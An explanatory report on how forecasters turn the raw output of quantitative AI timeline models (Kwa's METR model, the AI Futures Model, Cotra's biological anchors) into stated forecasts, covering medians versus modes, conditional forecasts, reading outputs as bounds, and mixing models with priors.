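# Subjective adjustments to quantitative AI timeline models

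## What a timeline model gives and what the modeler changes afterwards

A quantitative AI timeline model uses equations to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. The modeler supplies assumptions about computing power, research effort and the difficulty of the goal, and a computer calculates the resulting dates. The approach predates the current AI boom. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the human brain's operations per second and used the figure to forecast human-level machines in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report started from the computing needed to train something like a brain, and its median estimate was 2050. *AI Futures Model*, which describes a model released in December 2025 by a small forecasting group called AI Futures Project, includes both cases in its opening history.

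Two members of that group, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, each gave the dates the model produced with his own parameter values, and then the dates he believed. Modelers commonly adjust their results this way, but few lay it out so openly. The model's dates are the *raw output*, and the dates the modeler believes are the *all-things-considered forecast*, or stated forecast. The *adjustment*, which some writers call an overlay, is whatever the modeler changed by judgment to get from one to the other.

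### How a compute-based model produces dates

Thomas Kwa of METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, built a model small enough to follow by hand, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its central quantity is *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company doubles its training compute and new algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result, its effective compute quadruples.

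The model needs a link between effective compute and what AI can do. Kwa uses an S-shaped curve for the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can perform:

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*H* / *E*)^*v*)

Here *E* is effective compute, *H* is the value of *E* at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* determines how fast automation spreads as *E* grows. The curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so Kwa uses 99% as the endpoint.

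In Kwa's inputs, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and algorithms were improving fivefold a year at the start of 2026, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Kwa puts *f* in January 2026 between 25% and 50%, and 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2. With both at the middle of their ranges, the odds *f*/(1 − *f*) have to rise from 0.6 to 99, a factor of 165, and effective compute has to grow by 165 to the power 2.85, or about two million. At 13-fold a year that takes 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. Changing only 1/*v* moves the date from about the end of 2028 (at 1.5) to the spring of 2034 (at 4.2), a difference of more than five years.

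Kwa's full model departs from this arithmetic in two ways. Growth in compute slows after 2029, and automation feeds back into research. When AI can do half the tasks, human researchers concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice the labor and algorithms improve faster. In symbols, algorithmic efficiency *S* grows at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α · *C*^ζ · *S*^(1 − β)

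where *L* is human labor and *C* is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labor and extra compute help, and β sets how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out.

Nobody knows the right values for these parameters, so the computer draws a value for each from the range the modeler thinks plausible, runs the equations forward and records the arrival date. It then repeats the process with new values. Each simulated future is called a *rollout*, and Kwa's graphs show 40 of them. If 10 of the 40 have an arrival date on or before a given date, the *cumulative probability* at that date is 25%. The *median* is the date by which half of the rollouts have reached arrival, and in Kwa's model it falls in 2032.

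The AI Futures Model has the same basic structure as Kwa's model, but 33 parameters instead of eight. Its original version estimated the effective compute required for full coding automation by extrapolating METR's *time horizon*, the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The modeler guesses what time horizon would amount to full automation, and the model calculates when effective compute will be high enough to reach it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, later also set the requirement using AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer uplift to time horizon and revenue.

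### The milestones

"Human-level AI" is too vague to forecast, so each model forecasts a milestone with its own test. The definitions below matter because forecasts for different milestones can differ by years, even when the same person makes them on the same day.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra forecast this one. |
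| Automated Coder (AC) | AI for which a leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. |
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | AI that matches the output of a company whose coders are all as good as its best one, each 30 times faster and each in 30 copies. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI that can fully automate AI research, at the level of the best human researchers. |
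| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. |

The *takeoff* is the period from automated coding or research to far more capable AI. In its charts of past forecasts, the AI Futures team uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean TED-AI. The team's April 2025 model had SC as its headline milestone, and the December 2025 model has AC, which is somewhat weaker. The difference between the two headline dates therefore reflects the change of milestone as well as any change in the team's views.

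### Where judgment enters

The raw output of a timeline model depends on subjective judgment, as does any later adjustment. Modelers use judgment to choose the model's structure and parameter values.

Structure means the choice of equations. Kwa assumed that AI never automates every research task, whereas the AI Futures Model uses a curve that levels off above 100% (105% by default), so full automation does arrive. Kwa says he chose this and two other assumptions to be conservative, so anyone who would move his 2032 date later because "models always leave out obstacles" should account for the caution already in it. Structural choices can also move dates by years. With AI Futures Project's April 2025 equations and every parameter at Lifland's median, SC arrived in January 2027, but in the December 2025 model it arrived in December 2031. The team attributes about two of those five years to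 a smaller effect from AI speeding up its own development, since the older equations ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. About a year comes from counting the compute that experiments use, another from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and only the last year or so from new estimates of other parameters.

Parameter values are judgments too. METR's note describes its ranges as "basically educated guesses", which Kwa took from other models and from asking around. The AI Futures team likewise says that data support only some of its values and that the rest are intuitive. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how directly a personal impression can change a value. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human three years. He cut this requirement, which no one had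 measured, to one year because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The rest of this report covers changes made after the model produces its output. In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly because he suspected mistakes he could not identify and a shortage of training data, which the equations omit. He changed no parameters, so a reader who reruns the model with his values will still get late 2030.

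Because of that last fact, readers can identify raw output by checking whether the published equations and parameter values reproduce the number. If it appears only in the modeler's statement, it came from an adjustment. The test is needed because the distinction can be unclear in practice. Kokotajlo could have left his requirement at three years and moved the final date earlier for the same reason, with much the same result. A modeler who makes both changes would count the same impressive AI system twice.

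Some modelers also put their corrections inside the model. The *Direct Approach interactive model* from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates how much computing transformative AI will need. One of its parameters concerns how quickly trained human judges can tell real text from machine text. Epoch lacked reliable data for this parameter, so it took an internal poll and set the median at 53.1, with the middle 70% of the distribution running from 9.84 to 290. It then altered the resulting distribution because training runs of around 10^25 operations had not produced transformative AI. Most people would call that second step an adjustment if a forecaster did it in her head, but here it is part of the raw output because it is programmed into the model.

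A later model can also include a factor that people previously adjusted for by hand. Cotra's model had no term for AI improving itself, so readers who thought this important had to shorten the timeline themselves until Tom Davidson's 2023 version added one. That addition moved the median ten years earlier, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The size of someone's adjustment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model already includes.

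A harder case comes from November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) kept the model's equations and parameter distributions but discarded the rollouts in which AI did not speed up progress by about 1.7 times in that month. The median SAR date in the remaining rollouts was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 made the dates later. The filtered result is still raw output by the test above, since anyone with the rollouts and the filter can reproduce it, but the choice of filter is a judgment that significantly affects the dates.

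### Fixing the raw output before changing it

Before adjusting a model's output, a forecaster should record it in enough detail that somebody else could find the same numbers. The record should include the milestone, the model's version and date, and whose parameter values it used. The version matters even over a few days. On 8 January 2026, the AI Futures team corrected a fault in its published comparison of the old and new models, which moved the new model's SC dates slightly later. The choice of parameter values matters more, because Kokotajlo and Lifland get different answers from the same equations.

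The record should also include several points of the distribution. Kokotajlo's adjustment in December 2025 left his median unchanged but put more probability on both the next year and dates decades away. A record of only the two medians would not show this change.

An invented example will serve for the arithmetic here and in later sections. Suppose a model gives these cumulative probabilities for some milestone, with straight lines between the points:

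| By the end of | Cumulative probability | Probability added per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0% | – |
| 2028 | 25% | 12.5 points |
| 2030 | 50% | 12.5 points |
| 2035 | 80% | 6 points |
| 2050 | 95% | 1 point |

The numbers are round for convenience and represent nobody's view. Interpolating between the rows gives a probability of 12.5% by the end of 2027 and 62% by the end of 2032. The 10th percentile falls in October 2027, the median at the end of 2030 and the 90th percentile at the end of 2045. The upper half of the distribution is much more spread out than the lower half, which is typical of timeline forecasts because a milestone can be late by many more years than it can be early. The remaining 5% covers arrival after 2050 or never. The example therefore has no average arrival date unless somebody first decides how to treat that 5%, so the median is the safer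 summary.

### The most likely year, the median and the median-parameter run

Three different dates can each pass for "the model's prediction".

The *most likely year*, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability. In the running example, 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 tie at 12.5% each. A forecaster with this distribution could correctly say that no year is more likely than 2027, that the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is one in eight, and that her median is the end of 2030, three years later. These statements are consistent, but a careless summary could make them seem contradictory.

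The median of the rollouts is the date by which half of them have arrived. It uses the whole spread of the parameters.

The *median-parameter run* is a single run with every parameter set to its median. Modelers like it because one trajectory is easier to explain than many, but its date for a milestone can differ from the median date across the rollouts. Suppose a milestone requires both enough compute and enough data, and each independently has a 50% chance of being sufficient by the end of 2030. In the median-parameter run, both become sufficient at the end of 2030, so the milestone arrives then. But both are sufficient by then in only 25% of the rollouts, so the median is later. If either one alone were enough, the figure would be 75% and the median would be earlier. In a model with 33 interacting parameters, nobody can tell by inspection whether the median is earlier or later. The gap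 may be small, as in one simple extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues that gives July or September 2027 for SAR depending on whether it allows for parameter uncertainty. The same team warns that the gap is sometimes large.

Mixing up these dates caused minor public confusion at the start of 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that made the group known, narrated month by month how AI might reach superhuman levels in 2027. Lifland recalls in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. By then 2027 was only their most likely year, a point added to the web page in November 2025.

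When the new model came out in December with later dates, newspapers reported it as a retreat. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which had almost the same headline as the Guardian's report, said that a "leading artificial intelligence expert" had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". On 27 January 2026 the team replied with AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists three kinds of error in the coverage. Several outlets implied that the authors had been confident of 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year with the new model's run on median parameters. Those four also treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site then used Lifland's parameters by default and a note in a corner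 of the page said so.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Comparing 2027 with the run that gave December 2031 for SC makes the forecast seem to have slipped by nearly five years. The newspapers correctly reported that both men had moved later, but they misstated Kokotajlo's earlier date and how far he had moved from it.

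The team deserves and accepts some of the blame, because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new most likely year, which made the correct comparison hard to find. It later changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters. In the comments under a forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team reported that it had written to every publication and that the only one to answer denied any error. The January medians have since become outdated in the other direction. In November 2026, every author on the group's latest update thought SAR likely to arrive during 2027.

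### What the forecast takes for granted

A distribution of dates also depends on the modeler's assumptions about events outside the equations, such as governments restricting large training runs or companies agreeing to wait. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of arrival if no such event occurs. An unconditional forecast includes these events, each with its own probability.

For some time the AI Futures team had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but in practice the members had given the matter little thought, and some had assumed the opposite. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues decided that their forecasts would from then on be conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible". They thought this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.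 The November forecasts carry a similar condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Unlike the August condition, it does not exclude unintended slowdowns, such as those caused by a war or a collapse in investment.

The difference between a conditional and an unconditional forecast can be as large as a typical adjustment. Suppose the running example's 50% probability of arrival by the end of 2030 is conditional on no slowdown. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule out arrival before 2031, her unconditional probability is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0%, or 40%. Her median moves to the start of 2033, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% and hers reaches 50%, even if the slowdown would block arrival for only a few years beyond 2030. Her median and the modeler's can therefore be two years apart even if they agree about every technical question.

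## Deciding whether the output is a forecast or a bound

Two modelers can publish the same median, say 2050, and mean different things by it. One thinks AI is as likely to arrive before that year as after it. The other has modeled a single, expensive route to AI and suspects that somebody will find a cheaper one, so she treats 2050 as an upper bound on the median, which may be much earlier. Anyone who adjusts a model's output has to decide whether it is a forecast or a bound, because someone who reads it as a bound has already decided whether her own forecast should be earlier or later.

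Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report is the best case to study because she wrote at length about how to interpret the date its model produces, as did a colleague who defended her method and a critic who rejected it.

### Cotra's model and her own reading of it

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. Her model uses the date when somebody could afford the computation to train one AI model that would transform the economy, once many copies of it were at work, as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. She explains this in Daniel Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

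Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, goes through the steps. The human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second. Cotra raised this tenfold, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. She then used the record of existing AI systems to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model of that size. The answer depends heavily on the "horizon", meaning how long the AI must act before it learns whether it did well. She also tried three other starting points and gave each of the six a weight:

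| Anchor | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human childhood | 10^24 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% |
| All computation by animal brains during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

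In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so a training run of 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more money than exists. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years, and that the largest training budget would rise to $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. The model's date is the first year in which the largest budget covers the cost of the training run.

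According to Epoch AI's later review of published timelines, the resulting distribution gave a probability of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) rounds the median to 2050 and says it was close to her all-things-considered view at the time.

Cotra's 2020 report distinguishes the model's output from the probability of transformative AI in a section on turning the output into a view. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, quotes much of that section in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. The model estimates the chance that enough computation to train a transformative model with contemporary methods will be attainable by a given date, if prices, spending and algorithms follow business as usual. Cotra expected this to overstate the chance of transformative AI for a date as near as 2025, because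 a few years is not long to assemble data and testing. She expected an underestimate for a date like 2075, because somebody would probably have found a different path by then.

Cotra also saw a general reason to treat her probabilities as too low. Her model follows one route to AI, and a route that needed less computation would bring AI sooner. Some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that her probabilities were low-end estimates for this reason. But she thought that other distortions pushed the probabilities up, and she settled on reading the output as "a rough central estimate". She admitted that she reached this judgment by combining many considerations in her head. She told Filan that the correction for factors outside the model was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty inside it, where the estimate of required computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

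### Karnofsky's case for a bound

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), starts by conceding most of what skeptics had told him. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through one enormous training run by brute trial and error, as Cotra's model assumes, and he thought the model was probably wrong to treat computation as the only serious obstacle. He contrasts it with a climate model, which is designed to include every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature and so give a best guess. Cotra's model omits factors that people can already name and that will almost certainly matter.

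He still thought it informative because of what it implies about 2060. Cotra projected that by then a company could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, for models ten times the size of a brain on tasks where even one attempt takes a huge amount of computation. Researchers would also have had forty years to work on the other obstacles, with a lot of money available to whoever succeeded. He would be surprised if AI had still not arrived.

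Karnofsky then assigned probabilities based on how surprised he would be. He says "I would be mildly surprised if this did not happen" means a probability of 60–65% to him on most subjects. He lowered this to 50% for transformative AI by 2060 because he thought such a large claim carries a burden of proof. He put a range around each estimate to cover the views he could sympathize with: 25–75% for 2060 and 10–50% for 2036. These ranges are what he means by bounding, but the argument from plentiful computation supports only their lower ends.

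### From sufficient compute to a floor on the probability

Let *M* be the date on which, according to the model, somebody uses a sufficient amount of compute, and let *T* be the true arrival date. If the amount really is sufficient, AI arrives on *M* unless it has arrived already, so *T* is no later than *M*. In every future where *M* falls by the end of some year *y*, *T* does too. There may be other futures in which a cheaper method brings AI by year *y* although *M* is still to come. Counting both kinds gives

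P(*T* ≤ *y*) ≥ P(*M* ≤ *y*)

The right-hand side is the model's cumulative probability, so an upper limit on the date is a lower limit on the probability. In the running example, the model's 50% by the end of 2030 becomes "at least 50%", and the true median is the end of 2030 or earlier, though the inequality does not determine how much earlier.

Whether the output works as a bound depends mostly on whether the estimated compute is really sufficient, and Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast shows how such an estimate can fall short. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that the computing power he expected for 2010 arrived in 2008, without human-level AI. He had estimated the computation needed to run a brain, but modern methods need vastly more to train one. Anyone who read his date as the latest plausible one would have been wrong, even though his hardware forecast was excellent. Cotra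 accounted for training compute, and her weights also leave room for another omission of the same kind. They add up to 90%, and a commenter under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* explains that the remaining 10% covers the case in which no amount of compute would be enough with the ideas of 2020.

For the output to be a lower bound, growth has to be at least as fast as the model assumes. The running example starts from zero at the end of 2026. If orders of magnitude of effective compute accumulate at half the modeled speed, every wait doubles. The 25% that the model gives for the end of 2028 then belongs to the end of 2030, and the median moves to the end of 2034. If a forecaster had announced "at least 50% by the end of 2030", the true figure could be 25%. If growth is faster than assumed, the bound still holds but is lower than it could have been.

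Data and training methods must also be ready when the compute is. If they always take two years longer, the true probability for the end of 2030 is the model's figure for the end of 2028, which is again 25%, even though the model was right about every quantity it contains. Commenters on Karnofsky's reply disagreed about how likely such a delay was. One argued that money can buy the data, because a company that spends $10 billion on a training run can spend another billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years to collect it. Another answered that getting data looks easy only because the familiar examples are tasks for which data were easy to make, and that nobody knew what data a transformative system would need.

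Defenders of the bound rely on the claim that people find a near-best algorithm for a given amount of compute soon after that amount becomes available, as AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy summarizes it in an exchange that *Biological Anchors* reprints. If that is true, AI researchers with as much compute as biology used will do at least as well as biology did. Kosoy found one part of this argument suspicious because it requires a smooth relation between compute and performance that persists across very different algorithms.

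A forecaster who doubts the conditions can still keep part of the bound. Let *q* be the probability that all of them hold, and suppose for simplicity that this does not depend on when the compute arrives. Then

P(*T* ≤ *y*) ≥ *q* × P(*M* ≤ *y*)

With *q* at 70%, the floor in the running example for the end of 2030 falls from 50% to 35%, and it does not reach 50% until the middle of 2034. If *q* is below about 53%, the floor stays under 50% to 2050 and sets no limit on the median within the table. The simplifying assumption also makes the floor too high, because early compute leaves less time to prepare data, so the conditions are most likely to fail in futures where *M* is early. In the worst case, the whole 30% chance of failure falls in those futures, and the floor for the end of 2030 is 20%.

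The same arithmetic shows how Cotra could believe that her model omitted routes that need less compute and still treat its output as a central estimate. Suppose *q* is again 70%, and these routes raise the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 to 70% in the futures where the conditions hold. The total is then 49%, almost the model's 50%, even if AI never arrives by then in the other futures. The two corrections nearly cancel in this example, but they may not in general, and a forecaster who says they do should be able to put rough numbers on both.

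Karnofsky's stated probabilities fit this weaker floor but not the strict one. His two-in-three chance by 2100 is below the model's 78%, so he cannot be treating 78% as a minimum, and the weaker floor fits only if *q* is no higher than about 85%. He calls the bound "soft". In his plain-language summary, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he explains that he found the arguments that Cotra's dates were too late stronger than the arguments that they were too early, but preferred to err on the side of later dates. His best guesses therefore ended up close to her output. A reader who adopts the bound and then separately adjusts for caution may arrive back at the model's date, or later, without any new evidence about AI.

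### Why a bound on compute does not yet bound the date

Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses scaling laws, the measured relation between an AI model's computing budget and its performance, instead of comparisons with the brain. *Now this is forecasting*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how it extrapolates from these laws to the computation required to produce text that a trained judge cannot distinguish from human work over a long enough passage. A machine that could imitate a scientist's papers that well could presumably do much of the scientist's job. But a machine might also transform the economy while its papers were still easy to recognize, so the computation required for the imitation is best read as an upper bound on the computation required for transformative AI.

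An upper bound on the compute needed is an amount, but the model outputs dates. Suppose the sufficient amount is a million times the effective compute of the largest training run so far. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, somebody will have that much in six years. If it grows fourfold a year, it will take ten. A forecaster who assumed the faster rate would therefore set her "latest date" four years too early if growth turned out to be fourfold, even if her bound on compute was right. To bound the date, she needs a growth rate that she is confident actual growth will at least match. If she uses a middle estimate instead, her date will be cautious about how much compute is needed but not about how quickly it grows.

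The compute also has to go into one training run of the right kind. A company may own enough chips but use most of them to serve customers, or it may lack long, reliable examples of the work it wants the AI to imitate.

Whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular human brain on a computer, raises a similar difficulty. Epoch AI's review includes a model of when emulation will become feasible, with a median of 2064. The reviewers suggest that this date might serve as an upper bound on the arrival of transformative AI if machine learning progresses very slowly, but they note that progress in the two fields is probably not independent. Whatever slows machine learning may also slow emulation, so the bound is least reliable when machine learning is slow, which is the case it is needed for.

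Many timeline models do not produce a bound. The AI Futures Model's requirement for an Automated Coder is a guess at the actual threshold, so it can be too high or too low. Thomas Kwa's model has a few cautious inputs, but several others are uncertain, so its output is not a bound either.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, attacks Cotra's method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with imaginary opponents. One opponent, representing Open Philanthropy, asks whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound on the compute required. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the proposed architecture can work at all, which he thinks is probably false. He mostly suspects that a GPT-style model scaled up to human size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. He also argues that whatever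 did produce AI would use computation so differently that Cotra's quantities might not apply to it. He compares her method to predicting that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because a brain runs on 20 watts.

Yudkowsky's opponent then asks how he can call the estimate predictably too late if it is not even a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection has some merit. He explains that he thinks the biological estimate, on its own terms, provides very little information about when AI will arrive, and that he considers 2050 too late because of his own view of AI, which he did not derive from the estimate.

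A commenter under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* interpreted Yudkowsky as accepting that enough computation to rerun evolution would be sufficient, but considering this bound too high to matter for timelines. A reply pointed out that even the evolution anchor, which requires the most computation of the six, gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. That bound is loose, but many people in 2021 would have put the chance much lower.

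Yudkowsky also objects that a huge, careful report with many alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty will make readers trust all of it more, when the uncertainty should have led its author to discard the estimate. He repeated the point in a December 2025 discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where he wrote that a forecaster does better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things.

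Karnofsky's reply depends on whether brute force would work. He did not expect the exact GPT design to be enough, but he thought something close to it was a strong contender and that, with decades for further invention, this made the bound "tentative and probably true". He also saw the report as meant for people who start from the view that AI is nowhere close and can be ignored. It would not give someone who expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to brains an argument for changing her mind. He answered the charge of false authority by saying that Open Philanthropy had released the report as a set of draft documents for comment. Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), supports this, since she called her numbers "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the key graphs in isolation.

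Those requests had limited effect. Astral Codex Ten calls the report the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s and says its headline prediction was a date centered on the 2050s. Karnofsky is right about how the foundation presented the report, but Yudkowsky was more accurate about how readers would take it. People easily repeat a median but leave out the argument over whether to read it as a forecast or a bound.

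### How the two readings look in 2026

By 2026 Cotra's date looked about twenty years too late, and the retrospective by Astral Codex Ten traces the error to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. It relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

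Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her chief source was a study of image-recognition systems by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, a 68% improvement a year. She used her judgment to lower this rate because researchers could optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not yet for a transformative task. The image benchmark was an easy task, however, and later research found that progress on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple gains, is much slower than at the frontier.

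How much each part of the error matters is easy to see with a constant growth rate and a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the rough distance that the retrospective mentions:

| Improvement in algorithms per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, as Cotra assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| 68%, the measured rate without her reduction | 4.7-fold | 18 |
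| 200%, the later estimate | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| 200%, with the smaller errors corrected too | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Algorithms account for nine of the ten years, and Cotra's cautious reduction accounts for about four of those nine. Her actual median was more than 22 years after 2020, partly because she assumed spending would grow more slowly after 2025. Crox's own recalculation put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model and gave 2030.

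Underestimating growth is the only kind of model error that leaves the bound intact. A 2021 claim that there was at least an even chance of transformative AI by the early 2050s needs no retraction, but someone who treated the same year as a best guess has had to move it much earlier, as Cotra did in 2022 when she shortened her median to 2040. The condition that Yudkowsky doubted has also held so far. Astral Codex Ten finds that the scaling laws have mostly continued to work and that no new paradigm of the kind he had in mind has replaced them. He was right that 2050 was too late, but existing methods improved quickly, and he had put more weight on someone inventing new ones.

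The bound reading fared better, but it was also much easier to satisfy. A limit of 2100 would have held up just as well. In its favor, the bound would have moved a typical skeptic in the right direction. One participant in the December 2025 discussion recalled that in 2022 a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Cotra had projected $1 billion for 2025, and that part of her model was nearly right.

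The upper ends of Karnofsky's probability ranges have held up less well than the lower ends. In 2021 he had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. By 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the main range of opinion about when AGI would arrive ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so many informed people were giving probabilities above his limit. He had argued that too many uncertain pieces would have to fall into place by 2036. That was a reasonable opinion about what transformative AI needs, but an estimate of what would be enough to build it can't support that opinion.

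How a forecaster should read the output therefore depends partly on how she will use it. Cotra told Filan that the threshold that mattered most to Open Philanthropy was whether transformative AI was plausible within ten to twenty years, with a probability of at least 10% by 2036. A floor can be enough to answer that question. She also said that if the foundation saw no plausible story for transformative AI in the next thirty years, it would put more into slow investments, such as work with high school students, and less into current machine learning researchers. To justify that shift, it would need evidence that AI could not come early, which a floor does not provide.

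## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

Multiplying the model's probability by the chance that its conditions hold gives a lower bound, because it counts only the futures in which they hold. AI could still arrive if the conditions fail, so a forecast also needs to include the probability of that happening.

Modelers often make this correction for errors they cannot identify. A modeler can estimate the effect of a factor she knows is missing, but not the effect of a bug nobody has found. She can still ask how often models like hers fail and what she would believe if she had no model.

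### Mixing the model with a prior

The arithmetic comes from work on very unlikely catastrophes, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. If a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, argue Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, that is only the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. With *X* for the disaster and *A* for a sound argument, the full probability is

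P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The total probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

For a timeline, let *X* be arrival by the end of year *y*. The model's cumulative probability *F*(*y*) takes the place of P(*X* | *A*). The *prior*, *G*(*y*), is the probability the forecaster would give without the model, and it takes the place of P(*X* | not *A*). If *w* is her probability that the model is sound, her forecast is

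*H*(*y*) = *w* × *F*(*y*) + (1 − *w*) × *G*(*y*)

The weight *w* is the same for every year, because whether the model is sound doesn't depend on the year. The result is a *mixture*, the same distribution she would get by taking a share *w* of her simulated futures from the model's rollouts and the rest from the prior.

Ord and colleagues point out that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. They were thinking of arguments that are very unlikely to be flawed. A timeline model is much more likely to be flawed, so the correction can matter at every date.

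In the running example, suppose the forecaster gives the model a weight of 0.8 and her prior is 5% by the end of 2028, 10% by 2030, 20% by 2035 and 45% by 2050. Her probability for the end of 2030 is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. For the end of 2035 it is 68%. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% after 1.54 years, so her median moves from the end of 2030 to the middle of 2032.

She could also have reached the same median with a *shift*, which adds 1.54 years to every date, or a *stretch*, which multiplies the time from the end of 2026 to each date by 1.38.

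| | Raw output | Prior | Mixture | Shift | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 25% | 5% | 21% | 6% | 18% |
| By the end of 2030 | 50% | 10% | 42% | 31% | 36% |
| By the end of 2035 | 80% | 20% | 68% | 71% | 65% |
| By the end of 2050 | 95% | 45% | 85% | 93% | 88% |
| 10th percentile | October 2027 | end of 2030 | December 2027 | May 2029 | February 2028 |
| Median | end of 2030 | after 2050 | mid-2032 | mid-2032 | mid-2032 |
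| 90th percentile | end of 2045 | after 2050 | after 2050 | mid-2047 | spring 2053 |

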